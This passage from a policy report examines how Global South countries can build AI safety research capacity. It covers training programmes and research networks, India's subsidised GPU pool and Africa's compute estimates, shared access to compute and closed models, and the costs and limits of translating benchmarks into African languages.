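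Existing institutes more often share projects than staff. The Korean and Singaporean institutes are building a tool to identify and manage AI agents, according to BIIA's *Southeast Asia's AI edge lies in reading diverse risks*. Outsiders can sometimes learn by doing paid work for an institute. The founder of AI Safety South Africa led a team of four that completed four tasks in UK AISI's bounty programme, which pays outsiders for specified work. Such work gives people practice in evaluation without requiring a visa or a long time away from home, though they see only their own part of the process.

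Training for officials is usually much shorter. Clingendael (2026), a Dutch institute, gave diplomats from Southeast Asian countries a four-day online course on AI in December 2025. Four days may be enough for a diplomat to learn to ask better questions, but not to judge whether an evaluation is sound. Longer contact seems more promising. The Global Center on AI Governance runs a network that keeps policymakers from Rwanda, South Africa, Ghana, Kenya, Uganda, Indonesia and India in touch. These policymakers met privately at the India summit to discuss regulation, infrastructure and safety.

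### Two networks in the same hour

On 20 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit, organisers presented two networks of institutions, mostly from the Global South, in sessions scheduled for the same hour. Balaraman Ravindran is listed as a speaker at both sessions, and his engineering institute, IIT Madras in India, belongs to both networks. He warned that other networks were starting in Africa, in China and through the UN, and asked them to coordinate instead of competing.

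The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI is a group of research and civil society organisations. Its founders are Digital Futures Lab and IIT Madras's Centre for Responsible AI in India, the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, ITS Rio in Brazil, and the International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja, who directs Digital Futures Lab, argued at the launch that many countries won't have a safety institute soon and that independent groups close to the users can find harms that laboratory tests miss. She announced five projects for the first year:

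- benchmarks for AI in several languages
- a classification of harms related to gender, for use in reporting incidents
- guidance for governments that buy AI
- better evaluation methods, developed with ITS Rio and applied to effects on jobs
- tests of whether AI health tools meet doctors' needs

By the end of May the network had sent a submission to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, asking for local safety infrastructure and independent evaluation. It had also announced a Global South AI Safety Report, according to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026). Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate are its co-chairs, and the first edition should appear before the 2027 summit in Switzerland. The report could give researchers in many countries a shared project, which trains people better than another meeting. The benchmarks would be a stronger test of the network because developers could use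 them and critics could check them.

Governments chose the members of the other network, the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. Fourteen countries had nominated institutions by February, according to Digital Watch. Six are in Africa (Kenya, Ethiopia, Rwanda, Senegal, Guinea and South Africa) and five in Asia (India, China, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia). The other three are Brazil, Trinidad and Tobago, and Slovakia. Six centres had met in Dakar, and members were filling in an "offer sheet" of services they could provide to each other.

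The network formally began work in Geneva on 5 July with members from 19 countries and organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). Fudan University's account of the launch (2026) lists twelve countries and the African Union as signing there. Cambodia and Germany are new on that list, while Rwanda, Slovakia, South Africa, and Trinidad and Tobago are missing from it. Fudan, in Shanghai, hosts the Chinese member, which led work on the temporary secretariat and the detailed rules. The Saudi newspaper Okaz attributes the network's origins to Saudi Arabia and Kenya.

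A Tanzanian institute has since joined the network. The Citizen's *Tanzania enters Global AI network to drive digital transformation* reports that the institute's vice chancellor expects student exchanges, summer schools, matching curricula and joint approaches to evaluating AI systems, though these are still plans. Mehdi Snene, the UN official who works with the network, wrote in July that it must produce measurable projects and not exist for its own sake, in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *AI capacity building must turn global cooperation into measurable impact* (2026). Five months is too short to judge the network, but counting how many offers on the sheet led to an exchange would be a good start.

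### Does training drain a country?

Training that makes people employable in AI safety at home also makes them employable abroad. The Cape Town stipend would be about $38,000 a year, roughly a ninth of a junior research scientist's pay at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Some training programmes count it as a success when participants move abroad. ILINA's funding appeal mentions its record of helping Africans join top fellowships and leading AI governance organisations, many of which are in Britain or the United States. A donor worried about global catastrophe may not care whether a Kenyan researcher works in Nairobi or London, but Kenya's government might care if she was one of the few people who could have advised it.

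How much a country loses when a researcher emigrates depends on what she would have done at home. If no university or ministry would have hired her to work on AI safety, the country loses a good engineer or lecturer, but not a safety researcher. She may also do more for her country from abroad. Deep Learning Indaba (2026), which runs Africa's best-known machine learning gathering, gave an award to Hellina Hailu Nigatu, an Ethiopian researcher at Trinity College Dublin. She built tests for gender bias in machine translation in Amharic, Afan Oromo and Tigrinya. Seven Ethiopian students worked on the project as paid researchers, with mentoring and access to compute.

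Devon Jarvis, by contrast, stayed in Africa after his doctorate to set up a computational neuroscience laboratory. He had started learning machine learning as a volunteer at the Indaba in 2017. Both researchers won prizes, so we can't generalize from their careers.

Governments can require scholarship holders to come back, but this does little good if there are no suitable jobs for them. A post with a reliable salary, some compute, a few colleagues and money for travel seems more likely to keep people. South Africa is creating some of these conditions. The African Hub has a multi-year grant from Canadian and British public funders, and AI Safety South Africa sees growing demand for safety researchers at three universities. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) proposes that countries with similar needs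 form a "skills and mobility coalition" for specialised training and certification, though a certificate that employers everywhere recognise would make it easier for people to leave as well as to return.

Short stays abroad tied to a job at home probably build local capacity better than sending people away for whole degrees, though there is little evidence for this in AI safety.

### Visas, conferences and English

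Researchers find collaborators and employers at conferences, but some can't get visas to attend. Canada refused visas to African researchers who planned to attend NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, in both 2018 and 2019. ICLR, another leading conference, met in Kigali in 2023. AI Safety South Africa cited other countries' visa rules as one reason for holding its fellowship in Cape Town. It is hard to know how many people visa rules stop, because those who expect a refusal often don't apply.

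A lack of travel money can be as much of an obstacle. The Global Network Initiative's *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?* describes how its project with an Indian law university supported a Nepalese participant's trip to the UN dialogue. Local meetings avoid much of this problem. In 2025 the Indaba's local offshoots were active in 47 countries, and the main event published its first fully peer-reviewed proceedings. But people who decide whom to hire or which models to release are less likely to attend a local meeting.

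Language keeps other people out. Okolo and Raji point out that many of the leading AI degree programmes are in the United States and Britain and teach in English, and that most Global Majority countries are under-represented at the main conferences. AI models can now correct a paper's English at almost no cost, but better English won't make a reviewer in California care about Hausa-language fraud. A paper written for that reviewer may also never reach a Hausa-speaking regulator.

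### Counting people or counting results

Most published figures measure outputs, such as the number of people trained. AI Safety Asia says it has "engaged" more than 2,000 governance professionals in 16 countries, which could mean anything from a fellowship to a webinar. allAfrica's *55 Fellows Graduate From Pan-African AI Governance Programme* reports that the programme's leader said the real measure would be decisions in ministries and universities. According to UNIN's summary, the UN panel's brief also warns that training numbers are only a partial measure.

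Condor Camp, a training camp in South Africa in November 2024, is one of the few programmes to report outcomes, such as research produced or posts held. According to figures on Manifund, eight of its 24 participants (33%) applied for entry-level positions and two (8%) reached later stages. Six participants were starting safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch, and two had worked on UK AISI evaluations. These are decent results for a short camp, though the organisers reported them to their own funders.

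The African Hub set its targets in advance, which makes it easier to hold to account. The University of Cape Town's *Impact & Outcomes* lists them as training at least 20 researchers from seven countries, producing at least six publications, and influencing policy in at least two African countries. Outsiders can count the publications, but influence on policy will be much harder to verify. The Global Center on AI Governance reports 16 appointments to advisory bodies and academic positions, but these show the standing of its staff rather than the effect of its courses.

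Richer programmes also have gaps in their evidence on alumni outcomes. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* describes one graduate of this British fellowship who took a leading role on the International AI Safety Report and then moved to Microsoft. Profiles of successful alumni don't show how many others left the field.

Even a complete list of careers would not show what the training achieved, because a programme that accepts one applicant in 100 picks people who would probably have done well anyway. Comparing participants with applicants who almost got in would be fairer. UK AISI, for example, could check in two years what its 60 winners and the 41 shortlisted teams it did not fund have published. The Cape Town fellowship would need several more years of applicants, because ten fellows are too few to distinguish the programme's effect from chance.

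## How can compute and access to models be shared?

A research group with trained people and steady salaries still needs chips for its experiments. To study some questions, it will also need access to a closed model, which only the developer can grant. Companies, governments and charities have tried or proposed at least seven ways of sharing these resources.

| Arrangement | Who owns it | Who allocates it | Usual terms | How it tends to fail |
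|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company cloud credits | Cloud company | The company | Free up to a fixed sum, on that company's cloud | Credits expire and full dollar prices follow |
| Subsidised national pool | Private providers, in India's case | The government | Reduced hourly price for people in the country | Chips sit idle |
| Regional centre | The host country | The centre | Free or cheap for researchers in the region | Money for upgrades runs out |
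| Time on another country's supercomputer | The host country | The host's committee | A fixed number of GPU-hours per project | Access ends with the project |
| International pool | Not settled | A joint board | Not settled | Members stop paying, or hours go unused |
| Donated hardware | The recipient | The recipient | A one-off gift | Power cuts, missing parts, ageing chips |
| Researcher access to a closed model | The developer | The developer | Free credits or a contract | The developer changes or withdraws the model |

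### Credits and gifts

Cloud credits are the quickest help to give, since a company only has to add a sum to a customer's account. An investor quoted in *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (Kawale and Srivastav, 2026) says that credits keep computing affordable for Indian start-ups in their first year. After that, a start-up has to pay the normal price or rework some of its software to move to another cloud. Credits also don't increase the supply of chips, and the same article describes founders who had money to spend but waited three or four months for GPUs.

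The normal price of renting GPUs is usually in dollars, so a budget in another currency buys less when that currency weakens. The Nigerian naira fell from about 460 to the dollar in early 2023 to about 1,500 a year later. At the same dollar price, a laboratory in Lagos with a fixed naira budget could then rent less than a third as many GPU-hours as before.

Donated hardware has no rental bill, but the recipient has to power, cool and repair it. Shikoh Gitau, founder of the Kenyan technology company Qhala, used to work on digital projects at the African Development Bank. In a panel discussion transcribed in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026), she recalled that the bank had bought computers that nobody had switched on three years later. Rich companies also have trouble with power. *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026) relays a Business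 Insider report that Amazon stored some of its new Nvidia systems in warehouses because its data centres lacked the electricity to run them.

### India's subsidised pool

India's government wanted a national pool of GPUs quickly and thought building data centres would take too long, according to Hindustan Times' *AI mission crosses 34K GPU capacity*. The IndiaAI Mission instead asked cloud companies to bid to supply GPU-hours, and the lowest bid for each type of chip set its price. The companies own and run the chips, while the government decides who can use them at that price and pays part of the bill.

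The pool had 38,231 chips in March 2026, according to IANS (2026), and more than 45,000 by June, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. These totals may include chips that are not running yet. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission* reports that, as of June 2025, companies had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 approved chips.

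A study by the Centre for Society and Policy (2026) at the Indian Institute of Science, partly funded by Amazon Web Services, describes who gets access to GPUs. Requests for at most 50 GPUs and 5,000 GPU-hours get a quick decision if they don't include a subsidy. Senior researchers qualify automatically when GPUs are available, while students and junior researchers need their institution to vouch for them. A committee reviews larger requests and any request for a subsidy. It considers the project's clarity, national importance and social benefit, as well as the team's experience, and can grant a subsidy of up to 40% of the cost.

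Start-ups that build general-purpose models get better terms. According to Sharma and Munga (2026), in *South-South AI Collaboration*, the state can pay their whole computing bill in return for a stake of about 2–4%. The expected stake in Sarvam AI, the start-up with the use of 4,096 H100s, is lower, at about 1%, according to Hindustan Times' *Should the government own a piece of AI companies?*

The most commonly quoted price is ₹65 per GPU-hour (about $0.75 at ₹87 to the dollar), but that average includes weaker chips. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) puts the lowest bid for an H100 at around ₹140. With the full 40% subsidy, a user would pay ₹84, or $0.97, about a third of the late-November open-market price of $2.95.

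Despite these prices, most of the pool appears to be idle. If all 38,231 chips ran day and night, they would provide 335 million GPU-hours a year. By August 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects (ANI, *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, 2026), which is less than 3% of one year's capacity.

The official total of 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects must be incomplete, and it probably excludes the grants to companies building large models. Sarvam's chips alone could provide about 18 million GPU-hours in six months, about twice that total. By November 2025 the government had also committed about ₹4.4 billion in subsidies, which would be ₹472 for each hour in the total, more than three times the full hourly price of an H100. But adding Sarvam's 18 million hours only brings the total to about 8% of a year's capacity.

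Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* (October 2026) calls India's computing capacity severely underused, and Financial Express quotes a finding that nearly 80% of the GPUs sit unused. The Centre for Society and Policy found that users had been allocated 22,754 of about 34,000 chips by November 2025. That suggests higher use, but an allocated chip can still be idle, and some allocations may have ended since.

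Rhodium Group attributes the low demand partly to India's big IT companies, which prefer global clouds and mostly install AI services for clients instead of building models. Few start-ups train models, and most popular AI products in India are foreign and run on foreign clouds. Indian AI start-ups also raised only $1.3 billion in 2025. Yet some Indian founders were queuing for GPUs the month Rhodium published its report. One runs a robotics company that was waiting for cards it had ordered, which a pool that rents out GPU hours can't supply.

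India's government has responded by helping the companies that own the chips. Officials told Business Standard that the government will probably encourage these companies to sell spare capacity to anyone in the world at commercial rates. It also plans to add 10,000 chips and buy five years of computing time on them in advance. This would give the companies a reliable income, but the government would keep paying for the chips as they age. *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) argues that a chip is outdated within a few years and that India should spend more on data, because computing gets cheaper without subsidies. H100 rental prices rose during 2026, which counts against this argument in the short run, but it could still prove right over five years.

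### Safety research in the pool

The mission's budget allocates ₹4,563 crore (about $525 million) to compute, more than 200 times the ₹20 crore (about $2.4 million) for "Safe and Trusted AI". The published totals sort projects by type of user and don't show how many concerned safety. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 belonged to government bodies, 76 to start-ups and small companies, and 27 to academics and researchers. The committee publishes its approved projects every month, so someone could count the safety projects from those lists.

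Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research and development company at the Indian Institute of Science, wants safety researchers and people working on multilingual AI to get a basic compute allocation with little paperwork. Singh reports in *India's AI compute race* that Subbarao argues a first-come-first-served system favours institutions that are already good at writing proposals. A typical academic project uses four GPUs for 123 days, or about 11,800 GPU-hours, so giving allocations to a hundred such projects would take about 0.35% of the pool's yearly capacity.

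The small safety budget could pay for roughly 200 chips at ₹84 an hour if spent on nothing else. The low price and idle chips suggest that Indian safety research is mainly short of people and money for salaries, though an awkward application process could also keep some researchers away.

### Why the pool has not produced a frontier model

A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million GPU-hours on H100s. On paper, India's GPU pool could do nearly five such runs a year. The 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s from the first round of bidding, which have about the same raw speed, could finish one run in 200 days on their own.

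Those chips can't work as one machine, however. During training, thousands of chips must repeatedly combine their results before any of them can continue, so developers put them close together and join them with very fast links. India's chips belong to more than a dozen companies, with data centres in Mumbai, Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru, Noida and Jamnagar, according to Construction World's *India Data Centre Capacity Expands to 1500 MW*. The Centre for Society and Policy estimates that one frontier training run can need 10,000 to 20,000 GPUs and describes India's capacity as thinly spread. Sarvam's 4,096 H100s would need almost two years for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

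Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India wants to concentrate the subsidised chips on a few strong teams. That would make larger models possible. But if the final training run took the same share of research compute as at OpenAI, MiniMax or Z.ai, a developer would need 300 to 720 million GPU-hours for the whole programme, about one to two years of the pool's full capacity.

Skill matters as well as compute. The Indian Express' *India should stop counting its AI chips and start asking for results* says that DeepSeek trained its V3 model in under two months with about 2.8 million GPU-hours, on half as many chips as Sarvam had. Sarvam's model is well behind the best, and the article argues that chips can't explain the difference. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sarvam, because DeepSeek's figure leaves out the experiments it ran before the final training. Still, Sarvam could have run that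 final training six times with its allocation. The article recommends paying Indian lawyers, doctors and agricultural scientists to write tasks and marking schemes for training models, work that needs few chips.

Spreading the pool widely is less of a problem for safety research, because a typical project uses only a few GPUs, which can be in any of the six places.

### Africa's 2.5 million GPU-hours

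At the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026, Gitau presented an estimate that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year for training and research, or 7.5 million over three years. She said the continent has about 125,000 a year, or 5% of what it needs. She wanted a specific number because officials often ask for "more GPUs" without knowing how many they could use.

The estimate is very small for a continent. One chip running all year provides 8,760 GPU-hours, so 285 chips could meet the supposed need of 2.5 million GPU-hours, and 14 could provide the 125,000 supposedly available. Africa certainly has more than 14 AI chips, since South Africa alone has four AI cloud hubs. Gitau also mentioned that the African company Cassava is installing 2,000 GPUs, which would provide 17.5 million GPU-hours a year, seven times the continent's supposed need.

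In the same talk, Gitau suggested that Burundi might need 50 megawatts of GPUs, which is even harder to reconcile with the estimate of 2.5 million GPU-hours a year for all of Africa. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip that xAI's Colossus uses, 50 megawatts would power about 33,000 chips and provide 292 million GPU-hours a year, more than 100 times that estimate. The two numbers can't measure the same thing. The 2.5 million probably covers a limited group of researchers and developers, while the megawatts might include running AI services for the public. Without the method behind her index, it is safest to treat 2.5 million as a minimum for research.

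| What 2.5 million GPU-hours equals | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rent at the late-November H100 price | $7.4 million |
| Typical academic projects | About 210 |
| Share of the yearly capacity of India's pool | 0.7% |
| Share of one training run of 10²⁶ operations | 3.6% |
| Time on the whole of Colossus | 12.5 hours |

A single run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore use as much compute as this estimate allocates to Africa over nearly 28 years. On the same figures, the shortage also looks easy to fix, because a foundation or a middle-sized government could afford $7.4 million a year. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) in Italy told Gitau's team that it could donate 1.5 million GPU-hours, but Digital Watch describes this as a negotiation, so African researchers may not have received any of it yet. *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that UNDP has since signed an agreement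 with GSMA, the mobile phone industry's association, to improve access to compute in Africa.

Getting compute hours to people who can use them is harder. Gitau ranks countries by their demand and their readiness for AI investment. Nigeria comes first for demand, with about 110 million internet users and strong online commerce, but has problems with electricity and institutions. She advises governments to train people, prepare data and find good uses before spending everything on a computing centre.

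### Public supercomputers and foreign users

Many public supercomputers have enough chips to help foreign researchers substantially. One per cent of the capacity of a machine with 10,000 GPUs is 876,000 GPU-hours a year, about a third of Gitau's estimate. But taxpayers fund these machines mainly for local users, and the access rules favour those users.

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation opened as a pilot in January 2024, is for researchers and teachers based in the United States. A Kenyan researcher at an American university can apply, but one in Nairobi would need an American partner to lead the project. NAIRR's first call was for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Companies contributed chips, cloud credits and access to their models.

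EuroHPC, the European Union's shared supercomputing programme, generally accepts applicants from member states and from countries that have joined the EU's research programmes. The latter include Turkey and Tunisia but not Kenya, India or Brazil. A committee judges the proposals and gives successful applicants a fixed amount of computing time.

The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) is meant for people excluded by such rules. Switzerland's foreign ministry and two technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, launched it in January 2024 with partners that include a Finnish supercomputing centre and the organisation Data Science Africa. It pairs researchers from poorer countries with European scientists and gives their joint projects time on the partners' computers. The scientists provide some supervision, which should suit newcomers better than computer access alone. But each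 project needs a scientist's attention, so serving hundreds of groups will probably be hard.

Global South countries also share compute with each other. South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing, which the state owns and runs, is open to researchers across the 16 countries of the Southern African Development Community. Brazil's government owns the Santos Dumont supercomputer, and academic researchers are its main users. Mexico is building Coatlicue, a public machine with 14,480 GPUs, according to Sahasranamam's *How the Global South is reimagining the future of AI*. Sharma and Munga suggest that a group of officials from India, Brazil and southern Africa draw up common rules for buying compute and giving access to it. They think few small countries could copy India's pool, which depends on a large budget, many skilled people and bargaining power with suppliers.

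India could fill Africa's stated compute gap most easily. At the lowest H100 bid, 2.5 million GPU-hours would cost the Indian government about $4 million a year, and most of its chips seem to be idle. But under current plans, foreigners would pay commercial rates, so an African laboratory would get little it can't already get from other cloud companies. At the February summit, Indian officials also proposed Maitri, a platform through which countries could share compute, data and models. It is voluntary and non-binding, and nobody has yet committed a specific number of GPU-hours to it.

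Earlier projects of this kind had mixed results. In the 2000s India's Pan-African e-Network connected Indian universities and hospitals with African ones. Sharma and Munga report that it transferred some technology but suffered from delays, bureaucracy and confusion about who was responsible for what. They want participating countries to contribute their own money so that these countries don't just become dependent on a new supplier.

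### Copying Gavi or CERN

In June 2025 Fabro Steibel of the Brazilian institute ITS Rio proposed a "Gavi for AI", named after the alliance that has pooled money from governments and foundations since 2000 to buy vaccines for poorer countries. Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025) records his plan for three groups to handle the money, decide what to buy and distribute what is bought. Alisson O'Beirne, a Canadian official, argued that countries can negotiate better prices together. She also announced a $10 million commitment to an "equal compute network" with Britain. If all of that were spent on renting H100s, it would pay for about 3.4 million GPU-hours, somewhat more than Gitau's estimate for one year.

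A pool of poor countries has little bargaining power when renting AI chips while chips are scarce, because the companies that rent them out can often sell every hour to someone richer. Vaccine makers, by contrast, can sell extra doses cheaply to countries that would otherwise buy none, and still make a profit. GPU-hours also can't be stored. If a pool rents 300 chips and its members use only 60 of them in March, that month's hours on the other 240 are lost. An international pool would do better to pay for hours as researchers use them, or to start by buying idle time in places like India.

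Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy, and Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, recommend a different model in *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure*. They propose copying the computing grid of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The grid links 170 computing centres in 42 countries and gives more than 12,000 scientists rapid access to data from CERN's particle collider. Physicists log in once and submit a task, and the system finds a centre to run it. Gill and Dhar attribute the grid's success to years of investment in shared technical rules, secure logins and agreements between institutions. They want countries to start with common standards for access to compute.

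The grid works well for physics because each particle collision is a separate event, so centres can analyse different collisions without waiting for each other. Much AI safety research can be divided in the same way. A test of 6,000 prompts in ten languages could run in ten countries, and a laboratory could repeat a small experiment at five centres to see whether the result holds. Shared software would also make tests easier to reproduce.

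Training a large model is much harder to spread across distant machines because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Engineers have found ways to reduce this traffic, and in 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines spread over several continents. But a frontier training run is thousands of times larger, and developers still prefer chips that are close together.

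Most of CERN's data comes from one machine, and its users belong to a few large experiments whose members have agreed on what to study. AI researchers have no common experiment, so a grid for AI would also need some way to choose between projects as different as a Hausa safety test and a Brazilian crop model. Some of those projects might use medical records, which, unlike collision data, contain personal information that the law may forbid sending abroad. Companies rarely compete to rent the computers that physicists use, but they would readily pay for spare AI chips. A developer would also be very unlikely to put a closed model's parameters in 170 computing centres, if only for security reasons. A grid for AI would therefore mostly serve evaluations and small experiments on open-weight models, which is still a large part of what newcomers to safety research want to do.

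### Access to closed models

Leading developers give some outside researchers free use of their models. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credits, which expire after a year, and Anthropic has a similar scheme for safety research. That $1,000 would pay for about three runs of an agent benchmark, enough for a first study but not for repeated tests of several agents.

These schemes lower the price of black-box access but don't let researchers see inside the model. The developer chooses the projects, decides which countries it serves and can replace a model halfway through a study. Researchers who try to make a model misbehave also risk losing their accounts. In 2024 hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise legal and technical protection for good-faith safety testing. A researcher at a famous university can often solve such problems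 by writing to someone she knows at the company, but a researcher in Kampala is less likely to have such a contact.

People don't need the developer's permission to use an open-weight model. But they do need computing power, data and skills, as Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, points out in his foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026). That report recommends a strategy for public-interest compute that covers running models as well as training them.

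One promising solution is to host a large model once and let many groups study it. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project at Northeastern University in Boston with American public funding, lets researchers inspect and change the internal activity of open-weight models over the internet. A shared service like this would give a small laboratory white-box access to a model it could not run itself. Renting the 16 H100s needed to study DeepSeek's R1 costs about $1,130 a day. If 20 groups took turns and shared the cost equally, each would pay about $57 a day, less than the price of renting a single H100.

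No equivalent exists for closed models. A developer could keep its model's parameters private by running outsiders' experiments on its own machines and returning only the results. But its staff would have to check each experiment for leaks, and the researchers would have to trust the developer to run it correctly.

### Local hardware or remote access

Buying a chip is cheaper than renting one if it is used enough. An H100 costs up to ₹30 lakh in India, according to Hindustan Times, or about $34,500. At $2.95 an hour, the same money would rent one for 11,700 hours, or 16 months of continuous use. Before counting the server, electricity and technicians, a purchased chip would take almost seven years to break even if it were in use 20% of the time, and three years if it were in use about 44% of the time. Martin Tisné, who founded the public-interest organisation Current AI, warned at the February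 summit that some countries already have "white elephant" data centres that nobody uses properly.

Using compute in another country adds a short delay, which makes no practical difference to a researcher who submits a test in the evening and reads the results the next morning, though it could matter for controlling a robot. Critics of remote access often mention this delay. Shaun Seow of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance said that signals between India and Indonesia take 50 to 100 milliseconds, which he thinks makes sharing compute impractical.

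The better arguments for local hardware are about control. A hospital may be unable to send patient records abroad, even for a safety test. A foreign government can restrict exports, and a foreign company can raise its prices or close an account. In 2025, American officials drafted limits on chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the Indian Express. Local machines also give engineers practice in running them. Gitau's team put some GPUs in a laboratory in Nairobi partly so that people could see one. But a country that buys chips still depends on foreign suppliers for replacements and much of the software.

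For most countries that are new to AI safety research, renting compute seems a better way to start than buying a cluster. A server with a few GPUs would be enough for teaching and sensitive data, and larger experiments could run on rented or donated time elsewhere. Once researchers regularly use enough computing time to keep a cluster busy about half the time, the country has a reason to buy one, perhaps together with its neighbours.

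## How can data be shared on fair terms?

Researchers who have chips and access to a model still need data, such as questions to put to the model and reports of what goes wrong when the public uses it. Much of the data that safety research needs never leaves the organisation that holds it, although data ought to be easier to share than compute because copying a file costs almost nothing.

### Who holds the data

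| Kind of data | Usual holder | Main obstacles to sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Training text and speech | Publishers, broadcasters, websites, speakers | Copyright, consent, scarcity |
| Test sets | Universities, safety institutes, companies | Fear that models will train on the answers |
| Human judgements of model answers | Developers and their contractors | Commercial value |
| Incident records | Companies, regulators, newspapers | Legal liability, reputation, language |
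| Usage data | Developers | Users' privacy, commercial value |

Training data is scarce for most languages. Bayes, Azime and colleagues (2024) report in *Uhura* that each African language makes up 0.01% or less of the text in commonly used training datasets. The Carnegie Endowment counts linguists, data scientists and ordinary people who post on social media among the suppliers of African data. Most of the people posting probably don't think of themselves as suppliers.

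Developers pay people to judge model answers, and these judgements depend on local manners and law. In the Network's multilingual exercise, Vij and colleagues noticed that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoided a blunt "no", which speakers would find rude. A judge who expects a flat refusal could mislabel a polite one. Developers publish few of these judgements because competitors could train on them.

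Public incident databases rely mostly on news reports, but some laws now make developers report serious incidents to one authority. Under California's SB 53, the reports go to the state's emergency services office, which will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Under the EU's AI Act, they go to the European Commission. Neither law entitles a regulator in Kenya, for example, to see these reports. Governments could at least exchange short summaries that give the language involved, the kind of failure and the safeguard that failed, and leave out anything that would help an attacker. The OECD published a common reporting format in 2025 that could make such summaries comparable.

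Researchers outside AI companies have little usage data. The best-known public collection, WildChat, contains a million ChatGPT conversations that users let researchers record in exchange for free access. Anthropic publishes some usage totals by country, but researchers can't use totals to find dangerous answers that people received in, for example, Hausa.

### Making a test in a low-resource language

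The cheapest way to start building a test in another language is to translate an English one that researchers already know. Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024) did this for 17 African languages in *IrokoBench*. They chose three tasks, which were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, solving school maths problems, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They kept five of MMLU's 57 subjects, including geography and international law, that they considered culturally neutral and fairly easy to translate. Many of the others are hard to translate because African schools and universities teach them only in English or French.

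Uhura is closer to safety research. For it, Bayes and colleagues translated primary and lower-secondary science questions into six languages. They also translated TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on health, law and other topics, each designed to get a model to repeat a common false belief.

The next step is translation. For IrokoBench, a coordinator for each language recruited professional translators, who took about two months. They worked from English, except for Ewe, Lingala and Wolof, where they worked from French because most translators were more fluent in it. The knowledge questions in those three languages were therefore translated from English into French, and then from French into the target language.

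Pay for translating 1,020 pairs of sentences was $550 in South Africa and $356 in Nigeria, or about 54 and 35 US cents a pair. At those rates, the nearly 1,900 items in all three tasks would cost very roughly $1,000 or $660 per language, before paying the coordinator. Renting a single H100 for nine to 14 days costs about the same.

Native speakers then check the result. The IrokoBench coordinators corrected poor translations, and translators were paid only after this step. Uhura's translators used a purpose-built website where they could flag or skip questions, and coordinators settled the difficult cases.

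Adelani and colleagues also tried scoring translation quality automatically, on a scale from 0 to 1. In about 13 languages, most translations scored above 0.7, but Lingala, Twi and Wolof averaged around 0.5. The scoring model had not been trained on those three languages, so its scores for them were unreliable. Automatic checking therefore fails in the languages where qualified human checkers are probably hardest to find.

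A program can score answers by comparing a letter or a number with the right answer, but results depend on how the tester words the instructions. GPT-4o got 60% on the African knowledge questions with the best of five wordings, which the main results use, and 54.8% on average. Models can also get some answers right by guessing. In Uhura's science questions, a small Llama model scored 85% in English and 27% in the African languages, where guessing would give about 25%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones would do better.

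*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) combined 22 datasets, including parts of IrokoBench and Uhura, to cover 15 tasks in 64 African languages, but 60% of the languages appear in fewer than five of the datasets. Scores tend to be higher for languages with more text on the web, with Swahili (2.4 gigabytes) at the top and Wolof (5 megabytes) at the bottom. Testing each of two commercial models cost about $2,500, more than translating IrokoBench into one or two languages.

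AfroBench also has tasks that need no translation. It tests whether models can restore accents and tone marks by stripping them from ordinary sentences in five languages. Another task uses real tweets in 15 languages. One Yoruba tweet calls the Igbo, a Nigerian people, brainless. A translator working from English tweets would have had no reason to include it. Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled the tweet as abuse, and recognised it as hate speech only after seeing five examples.

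### What a translated test misses

Uhura's translators complained about many of the English questions, including which resource Nevada has led the United States in producing since 1961, what happens if you fly the American flag at night, and whether Africa is "the country with the most poverty". The Yoruba version of TruthfulQA has all 817 questions but the Zulu version has 786, so comparisons between the languages are not exact.

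Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, ranked 29 models on machine translations of MMLU and on tests written locally in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.89 where the local test covered ordinary school subjects, but only 0.51 where it covered facts about Sweden. Since 29 models make 406 pairs, the translated and local tests would put about 22 pairs in opposite orders in the first case and about 100 in the second.

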